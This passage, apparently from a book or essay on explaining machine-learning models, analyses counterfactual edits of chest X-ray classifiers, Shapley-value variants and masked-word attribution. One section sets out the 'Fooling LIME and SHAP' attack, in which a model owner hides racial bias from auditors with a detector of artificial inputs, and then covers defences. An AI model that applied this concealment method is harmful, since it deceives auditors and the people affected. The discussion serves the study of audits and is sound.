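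So far, nothing ties the generated image to the patient. G could turn every negative radiograph into the same convincing positive one. CycleGAN therefore adds a penalty for failing to recover the original after a round trip:

|F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|

If G generated the same image for every patient, F could not recover each patient's original radiograph, and the penalty would be large. G does best by keeping the patient's anatomy and changing only what is needed to make the image look negative.

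The generators changed how bright or dark the lungs looked, which fits how radiologists recognise COVID-19. They also often added or removed text annotations and side markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and they changed the brightness of the image borders, which depends on how the patient stood and how the image was processed.

Neither formula includes the classifiers, so none of this is evidence about them yet. CycleGAN learns how the two sets of images differ. If the positive images had both unusual markers and bright borders, G would learn to produce both, even if a classifier used only one or neither.

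DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the generated images to the classifiers, which usually assigned them to the opposite class. DeGrave explains this step in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* and concludes that the generators had changed things that the classifiers "looked at".

That is true of at least one of the changes, but the test doesn't show which. A classifier that used only the lungs would label a good imitation of a positive image as positive, and so would one that used only the markers. The preprint concludes that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers use, but altering one decisive feature would have been enough to change the label. That feature might even have been a pattern too faint to see, since neither formula requires the changes to be visible.

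### Moving a marker by hand

To isolate the effect of the side markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between one positive and one negative image. In another test on a negative image, they moved the collarbones and shoulders to the top corners, because shoulders tend to appear higher in the positive images. They chose both edits after looking at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output.

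They measured the effect in log odds. The odds are the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of no COVID-19, and an increase of 1 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
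| Shoulders of a negative image move to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

These effects are very large, but whether they change the diagnosis depends on the initial probability. If a classifier gave the negative image a one-in-a-million probability of COVID-19, the marker swap would raise it to about 51%. An initial probability of one in ten million would rise to only 9%.

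The last column comes from the control edits. For the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the images and recorded how the output changed. If r of n random patches have a larger effect than the marker, the p-value is

(r + 1)/(n + 1)

With r = 0 and n = 1,000, the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The other two edits each have a p-value of 0.005, which corresponds to r = 4.

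Pasting in a patch covers part of the original image and can leave a visible edge. The random patches do both as well, so the control shows that pasting in a patch of this size doesn't typically have such an effect. But the effect could still come from something in the marker patch other than the marker. Side markers usually sit in a dark area near the edge of the image, while many random patches come from inside the chest. The marker patch also includes some background from the positive image it was cut from. The brightness of the borders differs between the sources, so the classifier may be responding to the background around the letter, or to an unnatural edge where two dark areas don't quite match.

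One could test this by swapping the markers of two negative images. The edit would leave the same kind of edge in the same place, but the marker would still be typical of a negative image. One could also paste in a piece of background from a positive image without the letter. The control for the shoulders is already better in this respect, because DeGrave and colleagues moved the random patches to the same corners.

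The p-values come from comparing patches within particular images, so they don't measure how often markers matter across patients. Even a thousand random patches in one pair of images provide evidence only about that pair. Estimating the typical effect would require swapping the markers in many pairs.

No negative image in Dataset I came from the source with the positive images' markers, so swapping the marker takes the image outside the training distribution. The swap can therefore separate two features that the generators change together. Hospitals that use this style of marker also X-ray healthy people, so the classifier's response to the edited image matters in practice, provided the edge around the patch doesn't cause it.

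The shoulder edit is harder to relate to a real patient because it moves only the shoulders. In real radiographs, the shoulders are higher because the whole patient is higher in the frame. Cropping a strip off the top of the image would be more realistic, although it would also move the lungs.

### Adding a disease with a text prompt

Editing by hand works for a marker or a block of pixels, but few people could draw convincing pneumonia. GANs can generate disease, but Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025) point out in *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* that these models may leave out whole types of image and sometimes produce round blobs that a doctor could mistake for a tumour. Newer methods for editing medical images therefore tend to use diffusion models.

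*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that takes a real chest X-ray and a short prompt, such as "edema" (fluid in the lungs), and returns a version of the X-ray with that finding. The editor combines two existing tools without further training. The first, RoentGen, is a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from text and was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital. The second adds noise to an existing image and then removes it, as in the retinal study, but a text prompt guides the result instead of a classifier.

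Cooke and colleagues call the images RoentMod generates counterfactuals, but they choose the change first and then read the classifier's output, so these are input edits. Like CycleGAN, RoentMod runs without access to the classifier under test.

Cooke and colleagues took 100 X-rays with no documented finding and generated eight versions of each, one for every finding they wanted to test. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 of the 800 images without seeing the prompts. They judged 745 images, or about 93%, to be realistic. For six of the eight prompts, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99% of images: an enlarged heart, edema, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumonia, hernia and a lung mass. Emphysema was present in only 76% of the images meant to show it and lung nodules in only 70%, so the team dropped both from the later tests.

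The 93% is weaker evidence of realism than a result from a test like the ophthalmologists', who had to pick out the generated retinal photographs. The chest X-ray readers filled in a table of findings and could add a note if something looked odd. The researchers later counted an image as artificial only if a note suggested it was, so an image would have counted in RoentMod's favour if a reader noticed something slightly wrong but wrote nothing.

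Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the preprint that the absence of real images may have made this result too optimistic. The final version adds a second study that mixed 504 edited images with 504 real ones. The readers considered 487 of the edited images (about 97%) realistic. It would help to know how many of the real images they called artificial.

How well RoentMod appears to preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy depends on the measure. Cooke and colleagues compared each edited image with its original, and real follow-up X-rays with earlier ones of the same patient. The edited images were far more similar to their originals than the follow-ups were to the earlier X-rays when similarity was measured with one neural network's features, but less similar when it was measured with another's.

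### Findings that nobody requested

Cooke and colleagues tested the edited images on four existing classifiers, each of which gives a separate score for every finding. Two come from the software library TorchXRayVision, one trained on several collections and the other on the US hospital collection that supplied the negative images in Dataset I. The other two, ElixrB and Ark+, are foundation models, which are large networks adaptable to many tasks.

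Editing an X-ray to add a single finding changed every classifier's scores for all the other findings. Adding edema, for example, changed the predictions for hernia. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning, in which a classifier treats one disease as evidence of another because sick people often have several.

A simpler explanation for part of the result is that a classifier may be right to raise its score for an enlarged heart after the edema prompt. The readers found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with that prompt, and in 35 to 50% of those with other prompts. The high rate with edema makes medical sense, since a weak heart is a common cause of fluid in the lungs. Of the images with a prompt for an enlarged heart, 46% also showed edema.

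Some of these hearts may only have looked enlarged. The original X-rays had no documented finding, but the readers never assessed them, so we don't know how often the readers would have reported an enlarged heart before the edit.

Cooke and colleagues dealt with the unrequested findings in several ways:

- They removed images that the readers considered unrealistic or that contained an unintended finding outside the eight under study. An enlarged heart and edema are both among the eight, so this filter kept the images that cause the problem.
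- They compared the classifiers' median predicted probabilities with how often the readers had seen each finding. This is a sensible reference, but medians and frequencies don't have to match. If 46% of a set of images show edema, a perfect detector has an average score of 0.46 but a median of 0.
- They used saliency maps to check where the classifiers' focus had shifted. For the TorchXRayVision model trained on one hospital, the maps highlighted the area of the added finding rather than the area where the predicted one would appear. That supports the shortcut explanation, although Cooke and colleagues themselves cite evidence that some saliency maps hardly change when a network's weights are replaced with random ones.

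The main results are also medians, so they can be used to test the simpler explanation a little further. After a prompt for a lung mass, readers saw an enlarged heart in at most half of the images. A perfect detector would respond only to those images, so its median change would be close to zero. But the TorchXRayVision model trained on several collections showed strong changes for every finding after this prompt. Correct detection of clearly enlarged hearts cannot explain that, although RoentMod may have enlarged the other hearts too slightly for a reader to notice.

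Cooke and colleagues measured changes in percentiles, which rank each score among the classifier's scores for the whole collection, so small differences in score matter. Hernia is so rare that most scores for it are probably tiny, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 could move an image up by dozens of percentiles without making a hernia likely. Adding a lung mass raised Ark+'s predictions by 20 to 58 percentiles, and ElixrB's predictions for pneumonia and edema changed by 58 to 75. These results show that the classifiers respond to the edits, but not that they would give a wrong diagnosis.

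Comparing the four classifiers provides better evidence for shortcuts. They all received the same images. Ark+ showed the weakest signs of shortcut learning overall, even though it was the best at recognising five of the six findings in real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. If the higher scores were mostly correct detections, we would expect the best detector to respond at least as strongly as the others.

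Cooke and colleagues did not include a control edit for RoentMod itself. They compared each edited X-ray with the untouched original, so any effect of adding and removing noise counts as an effect of the disease. Both foundation models tended to predict edema whatever the prompt. This could be a shortcut, but RoentMod might also blur fine details in the lungs so that they resemble fluid. Running the same X-ray through RoentMod with the prompt "no acute cardiopulmonary process", which the team already used to generate healthy X-rays, would show how much of the change comes from the editing. The readers assessed each image individually, so one could also repeat the analysis on only the images in which they saw no enlarged heart.

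The evidence that the classifiers use shortcuts is therefore stronger for some findings than for others. A higher hernia score after adding edema is hard to explain as correct detection if no hernia appeared, though the enlarged heart, rather than the edema, might have caused the increase. A higher heart score after adding edema provides very little support for the shortcut explanation.

### Training on the edited images

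Cooke and colleagues also used RoentMod to train a new classifier. They generated 10,000 healthy X-rays, edited each one with all eight prompts and used 136,000 of the resulting images, together with real X-rays from 20,000 patients. The labels accounted for the unrequested findings. For example, an image edited with the edema prompt got a label of 0.92 for an enlarged heart, because the readers had seen one in 92% of such images.

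The table lists the new classifier's AUC first, then the AUC of the TorchXRayVision model trained on real images from the same US hospital collection. CheXpert comes from a hospital in California and PadChest from Spain.

| Finding | Same hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.950 / 0.907 | 0.809 / 0.756 | 0.798 / 0.734 | 0.907 / 0.890 |
| Edema | 0.901 / 0.766 | 0.760 / 0.682 | 0.762 / 0.702 | 0.796 / 0.762 |
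| Pleural effusion | 0.909 / 0.862 | 0.881 / 0.813 | 0.851 / 0.822 | 0.847 / 0.832 |
| Pneumonia | 0.746 / 0.678 | 0.541 / 0.521 | 0.549 / 0.525 | 0.675 / 0.664 |
| Hernia | 0.922 / 0.820 | 0.881 / 0.660 | not recorded | 0.898 / 0.784 |
| Lung mass | 0.854 / 0.810 | 0.606 / 0.617 | 0.578 / 0.565 | 0.833 / 0.841 |

The new classifier did better than the older model almost everywhere. On the hospital's own images, the AUC rose by 4 to 14 points out of 100, though the abstract still gives 3 to 19%, which matches the table in the preprint. The older model may have had an unfair advantage on these images, because it had probably trained on some of them. The results on MIMIC-CXR are less independent than they appear, because RoentGen was trained on that collection and its generated images could carry over information from it. On PadChest, most gains were between 1 and 3 points, and Ark+, which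 had trained on far more real data, beat the new classifier on every finding except hernia.

These gains may not come from removing shortcuts. In the US hospital collection, hernia appears in 0.3% of the X-rays, edema in 0.4% and pneumonia in 0.9%. These three findings have the largest gains on that hospital's images, so the classifier may mainly have benefited from seeing more examples of rare diseases. To separate the two effects, one could train another classifier on the same number of generated X-rays that are not edited versions of the same healthy chest.

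Cooke and colleagues repeated the shortcut test with the new classifier and found that adding one finding now changed the other scores much less. But the test images came from RoentMod, as the training images had. The training images nearly always had a high label for one finding and lower labels for the rest, and a classifier could learn this pattern without getting better at reading real X-rays.

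There is some evidence that it did learn the pattern. The new classifier tends to underestimate a finding when another one is present, which Cooke and colleagues call negative shortcut learning. They attribute this to each prompt adding only one finding. The underestimation could be a serious problem in a hospital, where a patient with pneumonia may well have fluid around the lungs too. They suggest adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the classifier.

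### Keeping everything else fixed

Other editors also make unrequested changes. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows the results of four earlier methods adding edema to the same X-ray. Three of them also changed the patient's predicted race, and the fourth changed the predicted age considerably. An auditor who used such images to study the effect of edema could measure the effect of race instead.

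The obvious remedy is to allow changes only in part of the image. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, combine the original x with the editor's proposal y, using a mask A that runs from 0 to 1 across the image:

x′ = (1 − A)·x + A·y

Where A is 0, the original pixels are unchanged. In a test on 2,400 requests, the editor made the requested change in 97.4% of cases. Only 93.5% also met the requirements for preserving other findings and for image quality, so an evaluation that checked only the requested change would have missed about 94 failures.

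Afaq and Raza's editor also uses a learned mask at each step while generating y. To test whether this helps, they trained a control version that only combines the images at the end. The full editor did better by 1.7 percentage points. In a blinded assessment of 240 requests, the difference was 1.6 points, or about four images, so most of the editor's success doesn't depend on masking at each step.

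A mask can introduce a visible border, like the edge around a pasted marker. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two masks. The prompt affects only the area inside the "edit" mask, and after every step the program restores the original inside the "keep" mask. The area outside both masks can still change, which helps the edited part blend in.

Pérez-García and colleagues needed the second mask because their diffusion model had also learned which things occur together. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain, so a model asked to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well. With a keep mask over the drain, they removed only the pneumothorax and found that a classifier still classified the image as showing one because it was detecting the drain.

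A keep mask over the heart might solve RoentMod's problem with edema in the same way, but someone has to supply masks for each image, which makes the method hard to use at scale. It also works only if the features that occur together are in different places. An enlarged heart takes up space that the lungs would otherwise fill, so a mask around the original heart would have to include some of the surrounding lung.

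Pérez-García and colleagues also studied a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative images came from different hospitals. They removed the signs of disease from the lungs in positive images but kept the hospital's markers, and the classifier still labelled the edited images positive. Unlike DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap, this edit doesn't identify which remaining feature is responsible, and it relies on the editor removing every trace of disease that the classifier can detect.

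## Shapley values and masked words: leaving features out of the input

To find out how much a feature contributes to an output, we could leave it out and see what changes. But a loan model that takes income and savings can't process an application that contains only savings. Any method that leaves out a feature has to put something in its place, and the explanation depends on what that is. If the bank's program reads an empty field as 0, leaving out the income has the same effect as entering an income of zero. When Pérez-García and colleagues removed a disease from an X-ray, their diffusion model filled the gap with healthy-looking lung.

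### Dividing a score among the features

Shapley values, one of the most popular tools for explaining models, come from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose n people earn money as a team, and v(S) is what a group S of them would earn without the others. Let them join one at a time, and credit each person with the increase in earnings when she joins. The increase depends on who joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

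φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not include person i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before her. This is the only way to divide the earnings that meets a few simple requirements. For example, two people who always add the same amount must get the same credit, and someone who never adds anything must get none.

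For a loan model, the players are the features, and v(S) is the score we would expect if we knew only the features in S. If we know all of them, this is the applicant's actual score, and if we know none, it is the average score. The Shapley values therefore add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. For every group in between, we have to fill in the missing features, and there are two main ways to do so:

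- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

E stands for an average and x_S for the applicant's own values of the features in S. The interventional version copies the missing features from randomly chosen applicants, even if the combination makes no sense, while the conditional version copies them only from applicants who share x_S. Frye and colleagues illustrated both methods with handwritten digits. If the features are independent, both versions give the same result.

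They differ in the earlier example, where x1 and x2 are equal for every applicant and have a mean of 1. Here the model is f = x1 and the applicant is at (2, 2).

| Features we know | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| x1 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If we know only x2 and copy x1 from random applicants, x1 averages 1. If we copy it only from applicants with x2 = 2, it is always 2. With two features, each one joins first in half of the orders, so the interventional values are

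φ1 = ½(2 − 1) + ½(2 − 1) = 1 and φ2 = ½(1 − 1) + ½(2 − 2) = 0

and the conditional values are

φ1 = ½(2 − 1) + ½(2 − 2) = ½ and φ2 = ½(2 − 1) + ½(2 − 2) = ½

The interventional values correctly identify the feature that f uses. But to get the 1 in the third row, we had to run f on inputs such as (0, 2) and (3, 2). Only a fifth of applicants have x1 = 2, so four out of five draws produce an input that matches no real applicant. The conditional values require only inputs from real applicants, but they give half the credit to a feature that f doesn't use.

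All four models that agree on every applicant have conditional values of ½ and ½. The interventional values of f differ from those of g and h, but match those of k, the model with the extra squared term. The average output of k is −8 if we know only x1 and −9 if we know only x2, yet its interventional values are 1 and 0. The squared term is symmetric in the two features and zero for real applicants, so its effects cancel out. Interventional values can therefore fail to reflect even very large effects outside the data distribution.

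### Explaining the function or the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version because they want to explain the function itself. When we learn that x2 is 2, we also learn something about x1, but typing a 2 into the second field doesn't change the first. Critics of the conditional version also require that a feature the function never uses get no credit. The original requirements don't rule out such credit, because knowing x2 improves our guess of the score.

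Aas, Jullum and Løland favor the conditional approach. They estimate which values of the missing features go with the known ones, for example by fitting bell-shaped distributions to the data, and draw from those. SHAP, the most widely used software, draws on both approaches. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula in 2017. But KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm for arbitrary models, treats the features as independent, so it computes something close to the interventional values.

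Frye and colleagues also prefer the conditional version. They tested both on 10,000 artificial examples, with 20 features each, for which they knew the right answer. In 99% of the examples, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest learned to identify these outliers without error. According to Frye and colleagues, the correct explanation of an outlier gives the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. A quarter of the interventional explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level, and two thirds failed at the highest. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

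The interventional explanations failed because the method creates its own outliers. If it copies some features from an example with a hidden value of 0 and others from one with a hidden value of 1, the features disagree. The forest then labels the mixture an outlier, even if the original five features are no longer in it.

This is strong evidence against using interventional values to explain outlier detectors, which respond to unusual combinations of features. But the test also suited conditional values, because Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact distributions that generated the data, whereas people working with real data have to estimate them.

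Frye and colleagues propose two ways to do this. One trains a kind of variational autoencoder to fill in the missing features. The other trains a second model to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs, which needs about a tenth as many runs of the original model. On survey data about drug use, where they could also calculate the best achievable squared error, the second model came very close to it:

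| Way of filling the gaps | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Copying from random people | 0.0634 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0536 |
| Second model | 0.0441 |
| Best achievable | 0.0436 |

Even so, the explanation now depends on another trained network, and mistakes in that network can look like properties of the model.

The choice between the two versions can reverse the sign of a Shapley value. Frye and colleagues describe a decision tree whose output we can think of as a patient's risk of death. Half the patients are severely ill, and 90% of these receive intensive treatment, compared with 10% of the others. The tree predicts a risk of 0.9 for severe illness and 0.2 for mild illness, and subtracts 0.1 if the treatment is intensive. A severely ill patient with intensive treatment therefore has a predicted risk of 0.8, which is 0.3 above the average.

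| | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional value | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Conditional value | +0.19 | +0.11 |

A doctor who read +0.11 as the effect of the treatment would think the treatment endangers the patient, although it lowers her risk in the tree. The number is positive because intensive treatment is usually a sign of severe illness. Frye and colleagues use the tree to criticise the interventional version, which gives treatment a negative share of the tree's overall accuracy. But I think most doctors would find the interventional values more useful for a single patient. Doctors can't learn from either set whether the treatment works, since the tree was only fitted to a pattern in the data.

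Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose of the explanation. A refused loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model and use interventional values. A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes affect a drug's success cares about the biology, not that particular model, so her explanation should be true to the data and use conditional values.

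They tested the second case with gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. Then they trained a linear model with the Lasso, a method that keeps few features and tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones. However many top-ranked genes they counted, ranking by conditional values found more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional values. The conditional values gave some credit to true genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of similar ones.

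However, an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over similar genes, did about as well with interventional values. Training it took seconds, while preparing the conditional values for the Lasso had taken six hours. If the goal is to learn about the data, choosing a suitable model may be better than choosing a more elaborate explanation.

The evidence for the loan case is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But for a linear score, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when we reset the feature.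 The interventional ranking was therefore almost certain to lower the predicted risk faster.

Conditional values can even give credit to features that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it got some of the credit because it is correlated with the other features. This could help detect discrimination. If a bank left race out of its model but used postcodes that reveal it, a conditional value for race would probably show the connection, though not whether the postcodes matter for some legitimate reason.

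Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values a "catch-22". Interventional values depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. For example, if one column is the product of two others, almost every random combination breaks that rule. Exact conditional values require a separate distribution for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

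Their other objection to conditional values is that the values depend on which features are listed. Suppose that knowing feature A or feature B alone doesn't change the expected output, but knowing both raises it by 1. Each gets a value of ½. If we add a column C that is an exact copy of B, the value of A rises to ⅔, and B and C get ⅙ each. The model's outputs haven't changed, but the total credit for B's information has fallen from ½ to ⅓. If B were a sensitive feature and C a harmless-looking stand-in, two auditors could report very different values for the same model, depending on whether they counted C as a separate feature.

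One proposed remedy counts only the orders in which causes are added before their effects, so a copy that B causes would get no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the person making the explanation knows about the causes.

I think Chen and colleagues' distinction is the most useful answer, but it doesn't remove these problems. A bank's customer who follows it should ask for interventional values, which are the easiest to manipulate.

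### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

LIME, a method from 2016, also explains a single output by running the model on artificial inputs. It makes many altered copies of the original input and fits a simple weighted regression to the model's outputs on them. The regression's coefficients are the explanation. In seminar slides, Slack (2022) lists advantages of such methods, including that they need no access to the model's internals, but warns that the explanations are highly sensitive to how the copies are altered.

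Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest owner can exploit this sensitivity. The owner combines three parts into one model:

- a biased classifier that decides by a sensitive feature such as race
- an innocent classifier that uses only unrelated features
- a detector that estimates whether an input is real

The owner trains the detector to distinguish real examples from copies in which randomly chosen features have been changed. If the detector classifies an input as real, the model returns the biased decision, and otherwise it returns the innocent one. Real people therefore get decisions based on their race, while most of the outputs that LIME and KernelSHAP collect come from the innocent classifier.

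The Shapley formula shows how well this works. Suppose the detector recognises every mixture of two people. The biased classifier then affects the interventional calculation in only two situations: when we know no features, so that the whole input comes from one random person, and when we know all of them. All features are added first equally often, and last equally often, so with 52 features each one, including race, gets 1/52 of the biased classifier's contribution. The steps in between give credit to the features that the innocent classifier uses.

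For this attack, the model's owner only needs to recognise artificial inputs, whereas training a model to mislead a counterfactual search requires knowing where the search will get stuck. An auditor could still find the discrimination by comparing decisions for real people of different races, at least if race isn't correlated with legitimate reasons for the decision.

A detector isn't always necessary. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value of sex, averaged over everyone, fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. The new network could apparently get the information that sex had provided from other columns, perhaps from whether someone is a husband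 or a wife.

We could describe this as hiding discrimination or as removing it. The new network doesn't use the column for sex, so the interventional value of zero is correct. It is misleading only if someone concludes from it that the predictions no longer differ between men and women.

Several researchers have tried to make perturbation-based explanations harder to fool. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* uses nearest neighbours to detect outputs that are unusual for the input, both to expose the attack and to defend against it. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt. Conditional Shapley values are the most direct defence because, when estimated well, they don't use artificial combinations of features. But they also give credit to features the model doesn't use.

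### Restricting the artificial inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise. They fill in missing features as the interventional version does, but keep only the combinations that fall in a region Z where real data are reasonably common:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′_rest) | (x_S, X′_rest) is in Z]

The size of Z determines what kind of explanation we get. In the example with f = x1 and the applicant at (2, 2), if we allow x1 and x2 to differ by a certain amount, the only v that changes is the one for knowing x2 alone.

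| Combinations allowed | v if we know only x2 = 2 | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = x2 | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| At most 1 apart | 1⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| At most 2 apart | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, x1 can be 1, 2 or 3. These values occur in 30%, 20% and 10% of applicants, so the average of x1 is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3)/0.6 = 1⅔. The narrowest region gives the conditional values and the widest gives the interventional ones. In this example, no region gives all the credit to x1 without using very unusual inputs.

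Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that uses only one of them. They calculated Shapley values for 500 examples and counted how often the unused feature ranked first. It never did with interventional values, but it did for 4% of the examples with restricted values and more than 30% with conditional values. They then added five times the unused feature to the function outside a region that contained 99.9% of the data. After this change, that feature ranked first for more than half of the examples with interventional values and about 10% with restricted values.

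They also repeated the attack of Slack and colleagues on COMPAS, the records about criminal defendants, and on data about crime in US communities. The biased classifier used only race, and the innocent one used two invented features that, unlike in the original attack, were correlated with race. With both interventional and conditional values, an invented feature ranked first more often than race. With restricted values, race ranked first for most people and an invented feature never did.

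This test was easier than a real audit. Taufiq and colleagues changed the model outside the same region Z that they used to calculate the restricted values, so the auditor and the attacker agreed exactly on which inputs were artificial. A real auditor would have to train her own detector, and if it accepted inputs that the attacker's detector rejects, the innocent classifier would influence the explanation again.

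The restriction adds little computing time once Z is estimated, but estimating Z can be difficult with many features. A smaller Z protects better against manipulation but gives more credit to features the model does not use. Taufiq and colleagues find that this misplaced credit is worst when the data occupy only a small part of the input space, which is also when ordinary interventional values rely most on impossible inputs.

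### Masked words

We could also replace each missing feature with a fixed reference value instead of averaging over many applicants. For f = x1 at (2, 2), the reference (1, 1) gives x1 a Shapley value of 1. The reference (3, 3) gives it −1, so the same feature now seems to count against the applicant.

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey treat the reference as one of five choices that define an attribution method, which divides an output among the features. The others are the value function, the kind of altered inputs, the path from the reference to the input (for methods that add up gradients along it) and the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers. They argue that no method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think asking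 which of two such explanations is correct usually means asking which requirements one prefers, so they provide a ten-item checklist of assumptions that a study should report.

With text, the usual reference is a mask token, a special symbol that stands in for a missing word. Most classifiers never see this symbol while they learn their task. To show why this is a problem, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider a hypothetical case in which BERT, a language model, is trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of the word "wonderful", we replace it with a mask token and see how far the output falls. But the training data contain only words, so they don't determine what the model should output for a mask token.

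Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "wonderful" a 95% probability of being positive, but one model gives the mask token 50% and the other gives it 90%. The word has an importance of 45 points in the first model and 5 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about it. The difference comes from the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and similar details. People expect a measure of importance to reflect what a model has learned from data, and Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" if it reflects something else.

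They distinguish this from the older objection that we can't know whether a drop in accuracy comes from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. They reply that, for a single trained model, there aren't two separate effects to tell apart. Replacing the words changed the output, and a model familiar with masked text would have been a different model.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words:

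1. replacing them with the mask token
2. stopping the network from attending to them
3. cutting them out, which shortens the text
4. setting their internal representation to zero
5. replacing them with words that a language model suggests, and averaging over the suggestions

They trained ten copies of each model on two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that a larger fall means the text is further from the training distribution. Accuracy fell least with the first two methods. The suggested words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because they should produce the most natural text.

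I doubt that lower accuracy means a language model's replacement words are less in-distribution. If the model replaces "brilliant" with "dreadful", the review still reads naturally, but its correct label has changed. A classifier that correctly classifies the new review as negative is then marked wrong against the original label. Accuracy is a better measure for meaningless fillers.

### Training on incomplete inputs

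Hase and colleagues propose making masked text familiar to the model by training on it. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. They call this Counterfactual Training, but it has little in common with Altmeyer and colleagues' method of the same name, which searches for inputs that produce a different output.

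The training reduced accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On incomplete texts, it improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and it almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words that they tested it with. (Averaging over suggested words would have been too expensive to use in training.)

Training on masked text also changed how well explanations appeared to work. A common test keeps only the most important words and checks whether the model stays confident. On the sentence-pair task, a random search found sets of words that made ordinary models 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. For models trained on masked text, the best sets it found left confidence 15.4 points lower than the full text did. Hase and colleagues suggest that words that push an output to an extreme are easier to find when the inputs are unlike the training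 data. The ordinary models' better scores are therefore not a reason to prefer them.

A 22.9-point gain in accuracy isn't direct evidence that explanations now depend less on chance. To show that, one would have to check whether models from different training runs agree more on which words matter. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the influence of the random seed disappears.

Training on masked reviews also changes which model the explanation describes. A model trained to predict a review's label from a tenth of its words predicts best by estimating the probability of each label given those words. The conditional value function equals this same probability when the model being explained has learned the data perfectly. Suppose reviews that contain "Oscar" usually also contain "brilliant". A model trained only on complete reviews may ignore "Oscar", but one trained on masked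 reviews can improve its predictions by using it when "brilliant" is missing. An explanation may then give "Oscar" some credit, which is correct only for the new model.

Like Altmeyer and colleagues' training, this helps a developer who is still building the model, but not an auditor who has to explain an existing model's decision.

Frye and colleagues took retraining further with the drug survey. They trained a random forest to predict from ten yes-or-no answers whether someone had used LSD, then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. This is good evidence that conditional values reflect how much information each feature provides about the label. For the same reason, it suggests that we can learn little from them about how a particular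 forest uses its inputs.

Retraining is also a common way to evaluate explanations of images. The best-known test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, works like this:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model on the altered images.
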